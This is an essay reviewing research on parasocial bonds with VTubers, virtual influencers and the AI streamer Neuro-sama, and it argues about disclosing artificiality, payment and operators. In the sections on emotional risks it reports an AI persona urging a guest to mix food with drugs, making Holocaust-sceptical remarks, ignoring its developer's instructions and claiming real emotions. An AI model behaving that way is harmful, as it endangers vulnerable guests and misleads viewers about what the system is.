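# Parasocial attachment to synthetic personas and the case for mandatory disclosure

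## Synthetic personas, parasocial bonds and what may be hidden from the audience

A synthetic persona is a public character, presented as an individual, whose face, body or mind is wholly or partly computer-made. The best-known kind is the VTuber (from "virtual YouTuber"), a streamer who appears as an animated avatar, usually voiced and moved by a human performer. Other kinds include virtual idols, computer-made singers whom companies market much like pop stars; virtual influencers, which post on social media and endorse products; and AI VTubers, which have no human performer. Viewers follow these characters for years, send them money and grieve when they stop. Psychologists call this kind of one-sided attachment parasocial. They have studied it since the early days of television, but mostly with newsreaders, actors and fictional characters, where the audience had a fair idea of who or what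 they were watching.

In 1996 the Japanese talent agency HoriPro commissioned Kyoko Date, the world's first virtual idol according to *Can't believe I'm crying over an anime girl* (Lee, Wang and Lu, 2025). Several actresses voiced her, and she released a CD and went on a radio talk show. She appealed to the business partly because she would neither age nor cause a scandal. Later virtual idols drew little attention outside Japan until Hatsune Miku, the illustrated character that Crypton Future Media introduced in 2007 as the face of its singing software. Kizuna AI began posting videos in late 2016 and popularised the word VTuber. Agencies then recruited performers in groups, chiefly COVER, which owns hololive, and ANYCOLOR, which owns Nijisanji. The pandemic lockdowns brought VTubers a mass audience. By August 2020, they were seven of the ten largest earners on YouTube from superchats, paid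 messages highlighted in a livestream's chat, according to *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers* (Wei, He and Tyson, 2025). Neuro-sama, a VTuber run by AI, debuted on the streaming site Twitch in December 2022.

Counts of VTubers come from tracking sites and are rough. Wei and colleagues put the number of active and influential VTubers in the tens of thousands. They also report that VTubers hold 31 of the top 50 places for all-time superchat income on YouTube, with between $1.1 million and $3.2 million each. *Virtual Stars, Real Fans* (Wei and Tyson, 2025) reports more than 6,000 active VTubers in China, 35 of them with over a million followers. Nearly all of them stream on Bilibili, where 152,000 paying members bring in about $3.5 million a month. That is $23 per member, roughly the price of the cheapest membership, so most of the money must come from people on the lowest tier,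 though the most expensive tier costs about $2,800 a month. Lee and colleagues cite figures showing that independent VTubers run 73.9% of VTuber channels on YouTube and Twitch but account for only 29.4% of the hours watched.

### Parasocial interaction and parasocial relationship

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl wrote about how radio, film and television seemed to bring performers into the viewer's own circle. In passages that Reagle's *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’* presents to students, they describe a "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer" and call it para-social. The performer works hard to create a sense of intimacy, which Horton and Wohl call an illusion because the relationship is one-sided and the performer can only hint at a response. They thought that for most people it existed alongside an ordinary social life and was not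 a disorder. They worried about viewers who had no other relationships and viewers who believed that the performer returned their feelings.

For decades researchers used "parasocial interaction" and "parasocial relationship" more or less interchangeably, but they now distinguish the two by how long they last. Parasocial interaction is a viewer's feeling of being in a two-way exchange with a media figure, and it ends when the video ends. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond that continues between viewings. A fan who wonders at work whether a streamer has got over her cold has a parasocial relationship with her. Repeated interactions can build up into a relationship (Boyd, Rocconi and Morrow, 2024, *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media*).

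A field study offers some evidence that parasocial interactions and relationships behave differently. In *Exploring everyday media use*, Möri, Wirz and Fahr (2025) tracked the Netflix viewing of 94 people for two weeks and questioned them before and after each session. Interaction scores were higher when people watched to escape from daily life or to have something to discuss with others, and lower when they were doing chores such as cooking at the same time. Relationship scores did not vary with any of these, though both scores rose with how intently people said they had watched. The paper's summary reports no situational influence on relationships, but its regression results include this one. The sample was young and four-fifths female, and the characters came from Netflix, so the finding applies to VTubers only by analogy. Even so, it suggests that showing people an unfamiliar influencer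 once and then giving them a questionnaire can measure an interaction but is unlikely to measure a relationship.

On these questionnaires, people rate their agreement with a list of statements, usually from one to five. The Experience of Parasocial Interaction scale measures interaction in the strict sense. *Connecting Generations in the Digital Age* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its six items, each of which completes a sentence about how the persona seemed during the clip, such as that she "was aware of me", "knew I was there" or "reacted to what I said or did". To measure relationships, Möri and colleagues used statements such as "I think [character] could be a friend of mine".

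Boyd and colleagues built a 22-item survey specifically for relationships with social media figures. It covers four things:

- interest ("I care about what happens to [NAME]")
- knowledge ("I seek out information to learn more about [NAME]")
- identification ("I have many of the same beliefs as [NAME]")
- a sense of company ("[NAME] makes me feel as if I am with a friend")

In a test with 606 adults, the scale's items worked the same way for followers of YouTube and Twitch personalities, so researchers can compare scores from recorded and live formats. Bonds were somewhat stronger among people who looked at a celebrity's posts more often (correlations between 0.09 and 0.30). The number of years they had followed the celebrity made no detectable difference.

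Much of the literature, however, rests on an older instrument that blurs the distinction. Schramm, Liebers and colleagues (2024), in *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters*, reviewed 281 studies from 2016 to 2020 and found that 86 used the Parasocial Interaction Scale, which dates from 1985 and was designed with television newsreaders in mind. One of its statements, in the general version quoted in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships in Early Adolescence*, is "I think this person is like an old friend", which describes a relationship rather than an interaction. A study that reports high "parasocial interaction" with a virtual influencer may therefore have measured a lasting bond, or a mixture of the two, and readers have to check the items to find out which. Schramm and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the studies were experiments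 and that most samples were young and predominantly female, so much of the evidence is correlational and comes from a fairly narrow part of the public.

### Livestreaming and the "one-and-a-half" sided relationship

Unlike the television performer Horton and Wohl described, a streamer can reply to the audience. Viewers type into a live chat, and the streamer reads some messages aloud and answers them while everybody else watches. When thousands of people are typing, most messages go unread, but viewers can pay to make theirs more likely to be noticed. Daniel and Kowert (2021), writing about Twitch, called this a "one-and-a-half" sided relationship, mainly because a reply is possible. They also list other features: strong ties to a community of fellow viewers, fan culture, a wish to be like the streamer, high emotional engagement, and the streamer's greater presence in the viewer's life, since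 someone who is live for hours several days a week is around more than a film star.

The viewer may know the streamer's favourite food, her exam results and the name of her cat, but the streamer has no personal knowledge of the viewer beyond a username and a line of text. Tjioe points out in *VTubers* that the streamer does not try to tell viewers apart or build a relationship with each. Tjioe also notes that radio listeners of the 1950s could write or telephone, so contact with the audience has since changed more in speed and frequency than in kind.

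Wei, Zhang and colleagues adopt a stronger term, "trans-parasocial relations", for bonds that performer and audience create together and in which the performer responds to the audience as a group. Their evidence, 20,728 comments that scroll across videos by elderly Bilibili creators, supports only part of the claim. Comments left on different days appear together at the same point in a video, so a viewer can feel in company even when the creator is absent and the other viewers have long since left.

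Live replies also complicate the measurement. The questionnaire item "reacted to what I said or did" was meant to detect an illusion of interaction, but a viewer whose superchat the streamer has just read out and laughed at is right to agree with it. High interaction scores in livestreaming therefore reflect both a feeling of interaction and actual interaction, and the questionnaire cannot separate the two. The item is even harder to interpret for an AI VTuber, because a system did react to the message but no person did.

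### Who is behind the persona

These characters differ a good deal in what they lack, though people commonly say that none of them exist.

Kizuna AI is played by an actor, as is every member of hololive. The Japanese term for this actor is *nakanohito*, "the person inside". Software follows the actor's face and moves a drawing to match, and over long unscripted streams the actor's own humour, tastes and anecdotes come through. The character's body and official biography, such as being a shark goddess from Atlantis, are fictional. Tjioe argues that viewers bond with "The Person Behind", an impression of the actor that comes to them entirely through the avatar and might be invented. When a VTuber says "I went to the bookshop", the speaker cannot be the cartoon, but viewers have no access to the actor either. To show that The Person Behind differs from the actor, Tjioe imagines a replacement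 who reproduces the first actor's voice, memories and habits exactly, and claims that the viewers' relationship would continue undisturbed.

Perhaps it would, with a perfect copy. In the nearest real case, Kizuna AI's company put several performers behind the one avatar, and Wei and colleagues attribute her downfall largely to that decision. None of the performers could have been a perfect copy, so the case does not refute the thought experiment, but it suggests that in practice the particular person behind the avatar matters a lot.

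Hatsune Miku is a voice synthesiser represented by a fictional character. Anyone with the software can write her a song, and fans have also animated her dances using a program called MikuMikuDance. Their work did much to make her famous. She has no performer behind her and no one author who speaks for her, so there is no fact about what she thinks of her latest single. Fans can hardly be misled about her private life when so many of them have helped create her public persona.

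Lil Miquela, a computer-generated young woman on Instagram, is a virtual influencer. According to a definition quoted by Lee and colleagues, specialists and digital agencies design and maintain such characters to help brands reach customers. Stein (2022) observes in *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers* that the characters post the same type of content as human influencers. Real people create these posts, but the life they depict does not exist. A hololive performer who recommends a video game has probably played it, whereas nobody has felt whether the jacket Lil Miquela wears is warm. This lack of real experience matters little in a song but more in an advertisement.

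AI models generate Neuro-sama's speech, personality and movements during the stream, so no human composes her replies, in advance or at the time. She began in 2018 as a neural network that played the rhythm game *osu!*, and by September 2025 she had 845,000 followers on Twitch and 753,000 on YouTube. Her developer, a British programmer who goes by Vedal, appears on the same channel as a small green turtle and sometimes works on her code live. Wei and colleagues found that her fans have transferred to him many of the worries that other audiences have about the actor behind a persona.

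These arrangements can overlap. Kyoko Date had a company team and several actresses, and COVER owns hololive's characters, though individual performers play them.

### What the audience may not know

An audience may not know that a synthetic persona is artificial, that a seller is paying for what it says, or who controls it. Disclosing each of these facts would take a different statement.

An artificiality disclosure states that a persona is computer-made or run by AI. Viewers don't need to be told that an anime face with cat ears is computer-made, but someone scrolling past a picture of a photorealistic influencer may take it for a photograph of a real person. An avatar also looks the same whether a person or a language model controls it, so viewers who can see that it is a drawing may still not know whether a person is reading the chat. They could not tell from the word "virtual" on a profile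 either.

A payment disclosure states that the seller paid the endorser or is otherwise connected to them. The same need arises every day with human influencers. The disclosure covers money from sellers, since money from fans is usually already visible in superchats. A seller can also own a synthetic endorser outright, which would make "paid partnership" an odd description of the relationship. For example, the browser company Opera launched a VTuber called GX Aura, and the anime streaming service Crunchyroll has Crunchyroll-Hime.

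An operator disclosure states who owns, scripts or controls the persona, which would tell fans whose interests the character serves. Viewers may lack this information even when they have the other disclosures. For example, someone can know that Neuro-sama is an AI and that a given stream has a sponsor without knowing how far her developer steers what she says.

| Persona | Artificial? | Paid by a seller? | Who controls it? |
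|---|---|---|---|
| A hololive VTuber | Plain from the avatar, though the human performer is out of sight | Not visible unless stated | The agency is public; the performer's name and any script usually are not |
| Hatsune Miku | Plain | Not visible unless stated | Crypton for the software, a different author for each song |
| Lil Miquela | Easy to miss in a single realistic image | Not visible unless stated | A team that does not appear in the posts |
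| Neuro-sama | Plain, and part of the attraction | Not visible unless stated | Her developer, on screen; how much he steers her is less clear |

Operator disclosure can expose a performer's identity, a risk that the other two mostly lack. Many VTubers conceal their identities on purpose, and Wei and colleagues report that doxing, the publication of a performer's real name or address, remains a primary concern for them. For an agency's character, the risk is manageable because the statement can name the company without naming the performer. But an independent VTuber is the owner, scriptwriter and performer, so naming the operator reveals the performer's identity. Independents run nearly three-quarters of the channels.

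## Whether people bond with a persona they know is artificial

One argument for disclosing that a persona is artificial is that fans might be attached to it because they mistake it for a person. If so, telling them the truth should weaken the bond or stop it from forming. If they would grow fond of it anyway, disclosure would inform them without changing their feelings much.

Parasocial theory does not settle whether people bond with a persona they know is artificial. Horton and Wohl called the performer's intimacy an illusion, but most of the viewers they described knew that the performer had never met them, and people have long been fond of characters in novels. But Stein noted in 2022 that earlier research had usually found stronger parasocial responses to humans than to animated figures, which gave some reason to expect artificiality to weaken the bond. Neuro-sama is a good test case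 because she is openly artificial.

### What Neuro-sama's fans think she is

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, surveyed 334 fans of an AI VTuber, interviewed 12 and analysed the chat from her streams. They recruited through fan groups on Discord and the Chinese messaging service QQ, public social media and personal contacts. More than half of the sample watched her almost every day. About half had not regularly watched human VTubers before, so her audience did not come only from their existing viewers.

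In one question, fans ticked every description that fitted their relationship with her. Of these fans, 72% ticked a technical project by a talented developer, 70% a virtual friend who provides companionship, and 69% a daughter to be cared for, which the fans call an "electronic daughter". At least 42% must therefore have ticked both the project and the friend, and they evidently saw no conflict between knowing how she was made and treating her as company. The 28% who did not tick the project are also unlikely to have been deceived, because a screening question had already described her as AI-driven.

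Only 45% ticked "a program with unknown limits to be tested and explored", from which Ye and colleagues conclude that more than half of fans reject a purely functional relationship. An unticked box is weak evidence of rejection, since people may have found that other descriptions fitted better. The friendlier options described her as a "virtual" friend or a "digital" daughter, so nobody who ticked them was claiming that she is a person.

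Almost everyone liked Neuro-sama (99%) and found her streams comforting (98%), as one would expect of people in her fan groups. More interestingly, 94% felt happy when she did well, and over half felt sad when she ran into technical trouble. The interviewees understood these feelings differently. One talked to her as he would to anybody else, while another, a high-school student, compared her own affection to liking characters from anime, comics and games, which is quite ordinary.

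Ye and colleagues call this a transparent parasocial relationship: people project feelings onto a persona while fully aware that she is not human. They present it as a reversal of classic theory, in which audiences respond to media characters as if to real people. "Reversal" seems too strong, since people readily become attached to fictional characters. The newer element is that Neuro-sama answers viewers' questions all evening, which an anime heroine cannot do.

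The phrase "fully aware" also needs qualifying, because fans knew that an AI produced Neuro-sama's speech but disagreed about whether it felt anything. The interview categories range from the view that she has emotions like a real person's, through the view that she rationally has none but seems to have them, to the view that she has none at all. In the survey, 19% of fans' answers about what had turned them into regular viewers concerned AI cognition and existence. One respondent mentioned streams in which Neuro-sama argued that her emotions were real, which made her seem like more than "just an AI to make money".

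Another 19% named special events. The best-known was a birthday stream for Evil Neuro, Neuro-sama's AI twin. Many viewers felt that Evil had been given less than her sister and were indignant on her behalf, and one respondent said their loyalty began that evening. People can know that Evil is a program and still think she was treated unfairly. Whether they are wrong depends on whether she has interests, which viewers can't learn from a label reading "this is AI".

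### Paying to steer the show

To see what fans do as well as what they report, Ye and colleagues collected about 21 hours of Neuro-sama's streams and about 23 hours each from Filian and Camila, two human VTubers with similarly chatty Twitch streams. An AI model used the minute of video around each superchat to classify the message as an attempt to direct the show or a reaction to something that had already happened. One of the researchers checked 50 of these classifications and agreed with them all.

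About 85% of the superchats (paid messages) sent to Neuro-sama tried to steer her, while over half of those sent to the human VTubers were reactions. When Neuro-sama was talking about her ability to remember things, a viewer paid to ask what she remembered about them, and she started a new segment in which she asked viewers for their birthdays and "remembered" them. One of Filian's viewers paid to wish her luck in a tournament she was nervous about. In the unpaid chat, questions and commands were the largest category of messages to Neuro-sama, at 26%, whereas general reactions dominated the other two chats.

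Ye and colleagues argue that a superchat to a human streamer mostly buys attention, while a superchat to an AI buys some control over what it does next. They think this makes people more willing to pay. Of the people who chatted during the AI VTuber's streams, 1.59% sent a superchat, compared with 1.18% and 0.83% for the human VTubers. Her superchat income also varied less from stream to stream. Its Gini coefficient, which is zero when every stream earns the same, was 0.24, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 for the human VTubers.

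These comparisons involve only one AI channel and two human ones, so any other difference between the channels could explain the gap in paying viewers. The researchers also left out special events, although 68% of the paying fans in their survey said they paid on special occasions. Neuro-sama's income was therefore steady across ordinary streams but may not be steady over a whole year.

The survey also complicates the idea that fans are buying control. Some 42% of respondents had paid. When these payers were asked for their one or two main reasons, 81% chose affection for Neuro-sama and 77% chose support for Vedal, her developer, so most of them cannot have chosen influencing the stream. This can be consistent with the logs, because somebody who pays out of affection still has to type something, and a question is the natural choice with a character who will answer almost anything. But about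 three-quarters of payers were partly paying to support a man they knew to be real, so the money is not a clean measure of attachment to an AI.

### Does consistency replace humanness?

Ye and colleagues argue that fans become attached to the AI VTuber Neuro-sama because her character is consistent. Fans consider her authentic because she stays recognisably herself, and they care much less about whether she resembles a person. The performer behind a human VTuber can slip out of character or quit, but Neuro-sama has no performer behind the persona. One interviewee praised her for a "complete role-play that never breaks character". Ye and colleagues therefore advise developers to work on long-term memory and a stable character before human likeness.

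The evidence doesn't fully support the claim that coherence matters more to fans than human likeness. In the survey, 83% of fans agreed that she has a coherent and distinctive personality, but nobody asked them which of the two mattered more. When they rated what had first drawn them in, 90% called her unpredictability important. Coherence and unpredictability can coexist, as they do in a good comedian, but consistency is then only part of the attraction. Fans also still describe her in human roles, as a friend and a daughter. *Virtual Influencers versus Real Connections*, a study of followers' own accounts of virtual influencers, also found that seeing human-like traits in the characters led followers to compare themselves with them.

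AI personas are also not especially stable. Vedal updates Neuro-sama regularly, and in principle a developer can change a character's voice, memory and temperament in an afternoon, which no actor could do to herself. Fans notice the changes. Wei and colleagues, who studied Reddit posts and YouTube comments about Neuro-sama, quote one fan who asked why she had lately become "more evil than Evil".

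Much of the personas' consistency comes from the audience. Wei and colleagues found that fans treat faults and accidents as character traits. When Neuro-sama ignores instructions from her developer, Vedal, fans call it teenage rebellion, and they treat her claim that 10 plus 9 makes 21 as proof that she is genuine. Her twin, Evil, appears on stream less often, so fans decided that Evil was the unloved child and used this to explain her bad temper. Of the posts about how the personas stay consistent or change, 31% on Reddit and 16% on YouTube discussed traits like these, which viewers had largely invented. Vedal sometimes adopts the fans' inventions. For example, Evil began as a variant of Neuro-sama and later became her sister.

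People who invent a character's childhood know that she did not have one. They are joining in a fiction, and they can use the fact that she is an AI as material for it. This supports the idea of a transparent bond better than it supports the consistency theory.

### The people around the AI

Fans may know that Neuro-sama is artificial, but they also watch her interact with humans. Wei and colleagues gathered about 108,000 posts and comments from Reddit and 136,000 comments from her official YouTube channel, from January 2023 to May 2025. They used a language model to select the ones relevant to their questions, and it was about 96% accurate in manual checks. Among the posts about what makes her appealing, the most common subject was her relationships with humans, at 18% on Reddit and 23% on YouTube, compared with 15% and 7% for cuteness. Viewers portrayed Vedal as a long-suffering father,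 and one wrote that her relationships with him and other VTubers "make her feel alive and give her a soul".

The researchers also looked for opinions on whether AI could soon do the job of a VTuber's human performer, and found 11,949 posts against the idea and 5,040 in favour. Because these are counts of posts, a few talkative fans could account for many of them. Still, a majority of more than two to one is striking among people who chose to discuss an AI VTuber.

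Many of the doubters gave the credit to humans. "It's not just AI, it's a guy called Vedal", one wrote, adding that he sets up the jokes and the collaborations. A smaller group, between 12% and 16% of the posts against, wrote about a lack of emotional connection. Their feelings were mostly for the character the community had built and for her exchanges with people, much less for an AI on its own. Some on the other side thought an AI was what a VTuber "was always meant to be", because no human is hiding behind the avatar.

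Neuro-sama is therefore weaker evidence about wholly automated personas than her fame suggests. Her fans know she is an AI, but they also have a likeable human on screen, human guests and one another. An AI persona whose owner never appears would lack much of this. The best hint that such a persona might manage without it is that about 8% of the posts on what is appealing concerned the relationship between Neuro-sama and her twin, Evil, who is also an AI.

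Fans of other AI characters also write to them as friends. *The Paradox in AI Influencer Engagement* quotes a comment to a virtual influencer that reads "You always understand me better than my real friends". The comment is good evidence of warmth, but it doesn't show whether the writer knew the influencer was artificial. When a character is photorealistic, researchers have to ask separately whether fans know this.

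### Emotional risks among viewers who know

Hu and Freeman (2026), in *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, studied the pleasures and dangers that viewers see in Neuro-sama. They took 1,891 comments from a YouTube channel where fans post clips of her streams. To keep popular opinions from dominating, they sampled more heavily from less popular videos and drew equally on comments with many likes and those with few. They excluded comments of ten words or fewer, so the sample leans towards people who explain their views.

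The commenters often saw feelings in technical faults. They found it cute when Neuro-sama lagged, took her random eye movements for glances at Vedal, and read a badly timed blush as embarrassment. Some of them also clearly understood the technology, and discussed training data and filters in detail. Neuro-sama adds to the ambiguity by asking questions such as "Do I feel real to you?", and after one of these conversations fans argued about consciousness for hours in several chat rooms.

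Hu and Freeman found concern about emotional damage in 9.25% of the comments, or about 175. One viewer complained that when a stream turns sad, the AI can immediately go back to joking but the audience cannot. Others objected that the AI feels no sadness and so treats other people's as a game. Hu and Freeman call this a lack of emotional accountability, meaning that the system is built to stir people's feelings but cannot return them in any meaningful way or take responsibility when it hurts someone.

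The damage can reach people other than the audience. One commenter was uncomfortable when Evil kept urging a guest streamer to mix her food with drugs. The commenter believed the streamer had been struggling with her mental health. Another commenter wrote that someone upset by something on stream had sent Vedal death threats. In early 2023, Twitch temporarily banned Neuro-sama for hateful conduct after remarks that included scepticism about the Holocaust. An AI cannot answer for its behaviour, so people blame its developer, who may not have expected it either.

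The 9.25% figure is a share of comments on one fan channel, so it can't be used to estimate how many viewers come to harm. Comments are also not clinical assessments, and many of these expressed worry about other people rather than describing harm to the writer. But the viewer who resented the sudden return to jokes knew that Neuro-sama was an AI, and objected precisely because she was one and could drop the mood at once.

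Ye and colleagues go further and argue that a notice saying "this is AI" doesn't protect people enough, because the fans they studied became attached to a persona they already knew was an AI. They add that her reliability may strengthen the bond. They recommend that platforms watch for signs of over-attachment, impose pauses on people who send many superchats in quick succession, and offer help to those who seem too dependent.

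The first step of this argument is sound, at least for these fans, but the survey does not support the step to dependency. It measured liking, comfort and the urge to join in, not whether watching had damaged anyone's work, sleep, savings or friendships, and a person can love a streamer without such harm. The study also could not measure the effect of a notice, since all its viewers already knew she was an AI. Someone who has followed a photorealistic influencer for a year believing she exists would learn something from the same three words, and might react quite differently.

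### Comparing human and virtual figures

Another weakness of all three studies of Neuro-sama is that they draw on people who kept watching. Someone who opened a stream, decided it was only a chatbot and left would be unlikely to join a fan group or write a long comment under a clip. Artificiality may put most people off, and her fans may be the exceptions. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning which streamer each participant watches.

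In Stein's experiment, 179 people, mostly students, watched a three-minute clip of either MeghanYeah, a human streamer, or CodeMiko, a virtual streamer who appears as a realistic digital woman. Both were dressed as witches and playing the same part of a horror game. Stein expected more parasocial interaction with the human, but it averaged 3.00 for MeghanYeah and 3.09 for CodeMiko on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error allows for a human advantage of no more than about 0.07 points, so the study is unlikely to have missed a larger one because of its size.

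Participants noticed that CodeMiko was digital. Only one failed the check on which streamer they had seen, and Stein excluded that person. The rest rated CodeMiko's appearance as much less human than MeghanYeah's (2.75 against 3.97). What they believed about her mind is less clear. They rated it as less human than MeghanYeah's (3.35 against 4.07), but still above the middle of the scale. That was reasonable, because CodeMiko's movements and reactions are those of a real streamer, Youna Kang, whom the clip did not mention. The experiment therefore compared a human face with a digital face on a human performer, and it provides little evidence about characters run by AI.

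The similar averages also reflect opposing influences. Participants who saw the streamer as having less of a human mind, or as less like themselves, reported weaker parasocial interaction, which lowered CodeMiko's scores. Something else raised them, possibly novelty, as Stein suggests. If so, the advantage might fade as virtual streamers become familiar. Participants also formed little bond with either streamer. When asked whether they wanted to see more of the streamer, they gave average ratings of 1.57 for CodeMiko and 1.72 for MeghanYeah, out of five.

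In a randomised experiment reported in *Sweet escape*, Mirowska and Arsenyan (2023) found that the most empathetic participants were more likely to want to follow a virtual influencer than a comparable human one, and considered her more socially attractive, though this did not hold under every condition. They suggest that virtual influencers provide an escape from emotional experience. People who feel others' troubles keenly may find it restful to follow a character who has none, in which case knowing that she is artificial would be part of her appeal.

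A single clip does not allow researchers to follow a bond as it forms, so Breves and van Berlo (2025), in *Causal Dynamics of Parasocial Relationships*, are developing a method that exposes people to a media figure repeatedly and measures their attachment several times. A Dutch experiment, reported in the trade press in MediaCat's *Study*, took this kind of approach. For a month, 185 young women looked at a post or story from an influencer every day and answered questions about their connection with her five times. Some followed a human influencer, and others followed a "virtual" one with the same profile. The researchers had altered the virtual influencer's photographs with a Snapchat cartoon filter and added hashtags such as #virtualinfluencer.

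The two groups of women moved through the stages of a parasocial relationship in similar ways, although the researchers had expected more of them to reach the later stages with the human influencer. The four stages were forming a first impression, looking for more information, following more closely, and making the influencer part of one's own identity. When the researchers announced on the last day that there would be no more posts, the two groups also reported similar feelings about losing the influencer.

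If the women believed the influencer was artificial, this would be the best available evidence that artificiality does not hinder a bond. MediaCat does not report whether they believed this or whether they noticed the hashtags. They may not have, because plenty of real women post pictures with a Snapchat filter, and a participant could easily have taken the "virtual" influencer for one of them. Both groups would then have been following someone they thought was real, so similar results would be expected. The pictures also showed a real woman under the filter, along with any warmth her poses and surroundings conveyed.

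None of these studies compares people who know that a persona is artificial with people who have been deceived about the same persona. Neuro-sama's fans all know that she is artificial. Stein's participants could see that CodeMiko was digital but had to guess who was moving her. It is uncertain what the Dutch participants believed. A direct test would have people follow one AI-run character for several weeks, tell only half of them at the start that an AI runs her, and ask everyone at the end what they had believed. The existing studies provide good evidence that knowing does not prevent attachment in some people, but no estimate of how much stronger their attachment would have been if they had thought the persona was human.

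## What fans are attached to, and what happens when a persona ends

Most VTubers, unlike Neuro-sama, have a performer behind them. Their fans could be attached to the character, the performer, or the combination of the two. Two thought experiments help distinguish these attachments. If an agency hired a different actor to play the same avatar, a fan of the character should keep watching, while a fan of the performer should drift away. If the original actor instead started a new channel as a cartoon fox with a new name and life story, a fan of the performer should follow her, while a fan of the character would have nobody to follow. A fan attached to the combination would be disappointed in both cases.

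Companies have replaced the performers behind VTubers, and performers have given up popular avatars, but never as clean experiments. Both changes usually follow some trouble, so fans react to the trouble as well as to the change.

### A new performer behind the same avatar

In May 2019 Activ8, the company behind Kizuna AI, asked viewers in a video title whether they would believe there were four of her. The four looked alike but had different voice actors (Morrissy, 2019, *Chinese Kizuna Ai Fans Revolt Amid Rumors*). A fifth, who spoke Chinese and had her own design, joined on 30 June. The original performer then appeared less often, one of the newcomers voiced commercials, and fans began to suspect that the company was phasing the original performer out. Activ8 had announced no such plan, but an official statement on 8 August did not address the original performer's future.

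In just over a week that August, Kizuna AI's channel on Bilibili lost roughly 100,000 of its nearly one million subscribers. One cause was fear of losing the performer, and the other was a pair of videos, posted on 6 August, that showed the character with a sexual facial expression familiar from pornographic manga. Fans called this disrespectful to the original character, so some of those who left were defending the character, not the actor. About nine in ten subscribers stayed, but many people stay subscribed to channels they no longer watch, so the count does not show how many were still watching.

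According to a log kept by a fan, krazete, the company said the newcomers had taken over the channels so that audiences could get to know them while the original concentrated on music. krazete argues that the newcomers mainly lightened her workload and that nobody was forcing her out. A fan's log is weak evidence of a company's motives, but the suspicion that she was being forced out was enough to cause the revolt. In April 2020 the voice actor Nozomi Kasuga became an adviser to a new company dedicated to Kizuna AI, according to Neo Tokyo 2099's *kizuna ai alter ego aiipii to graduate and cease activities* (2020). In May two of the newcomers got their own Twitter accounts as separate characters, and by August one of them was due to retire.

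The company had in effect gone back to one performer per character, but viewers kept asking about the voice. In *Kizuna Ai Insists Her Voice Actor Was Never Changed in Recent Video*, Morrissy (2021) describes Kizuna AI telling them in mock fury that her voice had always been the same and that "There's no one behind me!"

An early study, however, found that most viewers did not think it would matter if an agency replaced the performer behind their own favourite character. For *More Kawaii than a Real-Person Live Streamer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 dedicated viewers, mostly young men and mostly students, all of whom knew of such replacements. Some said that the quality of a stream came from a whole team, and that a good team could keep it up with somebody else in the role. Others thought a more experienced actor might be an improvement. One liked to imagine successive performers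 as stages in the character's life.

The question was hypothetical, which is one reason to discount these answers. People can find it easy to accept the loss of a voice they still expect to hear. All the interviewees also said they would not accept a new performer without confirming that the company had treated the old one fairly. In April 2019, four performers in the group Game Club accused their company of imposing overtime and of sexual harassment. The company soon replaced all four, viewers boycotted the project, and it closed. When a performer in another group, ReVdol, resigned for personal reasons, viewers mostly supported the decision.

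The Game Club boycott shows that viewers cared about the performers, but not that they felt attached to them. People also boycott clothing brands over factory conditions without feeling any bond with the workers. Still, someone who cared only about the avatars would have had no reason to stop watching. Lu and colleagues add that viewers can hardly tell when an agency quietly swaps performers, and they recommend that companies disclose how they treat the people behind the avatars.

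Agencies now rarely try to replace the performer behind an avatar. When a performer leaves, the agency normally retires the avatar too, so much of the newer evidence concerns performers who return with a different persona.

### The same performer behind a new avatar

In interviews, fans attribute their attachment mostly to the performer. For *Entertainers Between Real and Virtual*, Yin, Shen and Xiao (2025) interviewed 21 regular viewers, who watched VTubers for an average of nine hours a week. All of them named personality as a main reason for watching a particular VTuber, and they generally took that personality to be the performer's own. Several said the character's design first attracted them, but they kept watching because of the performer. New VTubers tend to play the official character strictly at first and show more of themselves over the following months, so long-standing fans have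 seen more of the performer than newcomers have.

But the avatar also matters to fans. One interviewee said of the same personality with a different avatar, "I might not get into them", and another thought that even a great personality would not be enough. These remarks concern how a bond begins. A fan who would never have started watching a performer with a particular avatar might still keep watching if she switched to it after three years. A few interviewees valued the avatar for keeping the performer at a distance. One found it comforting to enjoy a stream without having to commit to supporting a person.

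When a VTuber performer returns under a new avatar and name, fans call it a reincarnation. The agency usually owns the old avatar, so the performer has to leave it behind. A non-disclosure agreement often forbids linking the two identities in public. Wei and Tyson (2026), in *Understanding the Consequences of VTuber Reincarnation*, studied 12 such cases. All the original personas had at least 200,000 followers, and 11 of the 12 belonged to hololive or Nijisanji. To trace where their audiences went, they collected 728,604 livestreams by 1,972 VTubers on YouTube, with more than 4.5 billion chat messages, superchats and membership records.

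The study compared the 30 days before each persona's final stream with the first 30 days of the new one, extending either period where necessary to include 20 streams. The number of individual paying viewers fell by 76.3% on average, and it fell steeply in every case. The number of viewers fell by 42.8% and the number of chat messages by 33.4%. Two of the performers had slightly busier chats than before, so a performer can keep an active chat after a reincarnation and still lose most of their paying viewers.

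Of the people who had paid the old persona, 13% paid the new one and about a quarter posted messages on the new channel without paying. The remaining 61% did neither, though some may have watched, since the records include only people who typed or paid. Among former payers who did not reappear, 65% did not take up any other VTuber, while 20% became active with one from the same agency. These figures suggest that VTubers are poor substitutes for one another. Wei and Tyson also report that the fans who did not take up another VTuber watched about half as many streams as before, but part of that drop is probably because the streams they used to watch no longer existed.

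Wei and Tyson attribute the split to what people had been attached to. They argue that fans of the performer followed her, while fans of the persona left because it was gone. This is plausible, but they infer the attachment from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and nobody asked the fans. A devoted fan of the performer might be missing from the figures for several other reasons.

The simplest explanation for why some former paying fans did not follow the performer to her new persona is that they did not know about it. Because she cannot announce who she used to be, the news spreads through hints and fan forums. Of the former paying fans who eventually arrived, only 51% were there for the first stream, and 14% had still not come after ten streams. Others may never have found out, and some may have followed under a different account, which would make them look like new viewers.

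The performer has lost the agency's publicity as well as her avatar. An agency promotes its VTubers and puts them on each other's streams, and she will no longer appear on the colleagues' channels where some viewers found her. If her audience shrinks for this reason, the decline is weak evidence of whether viewers were attached to the character or the performer.

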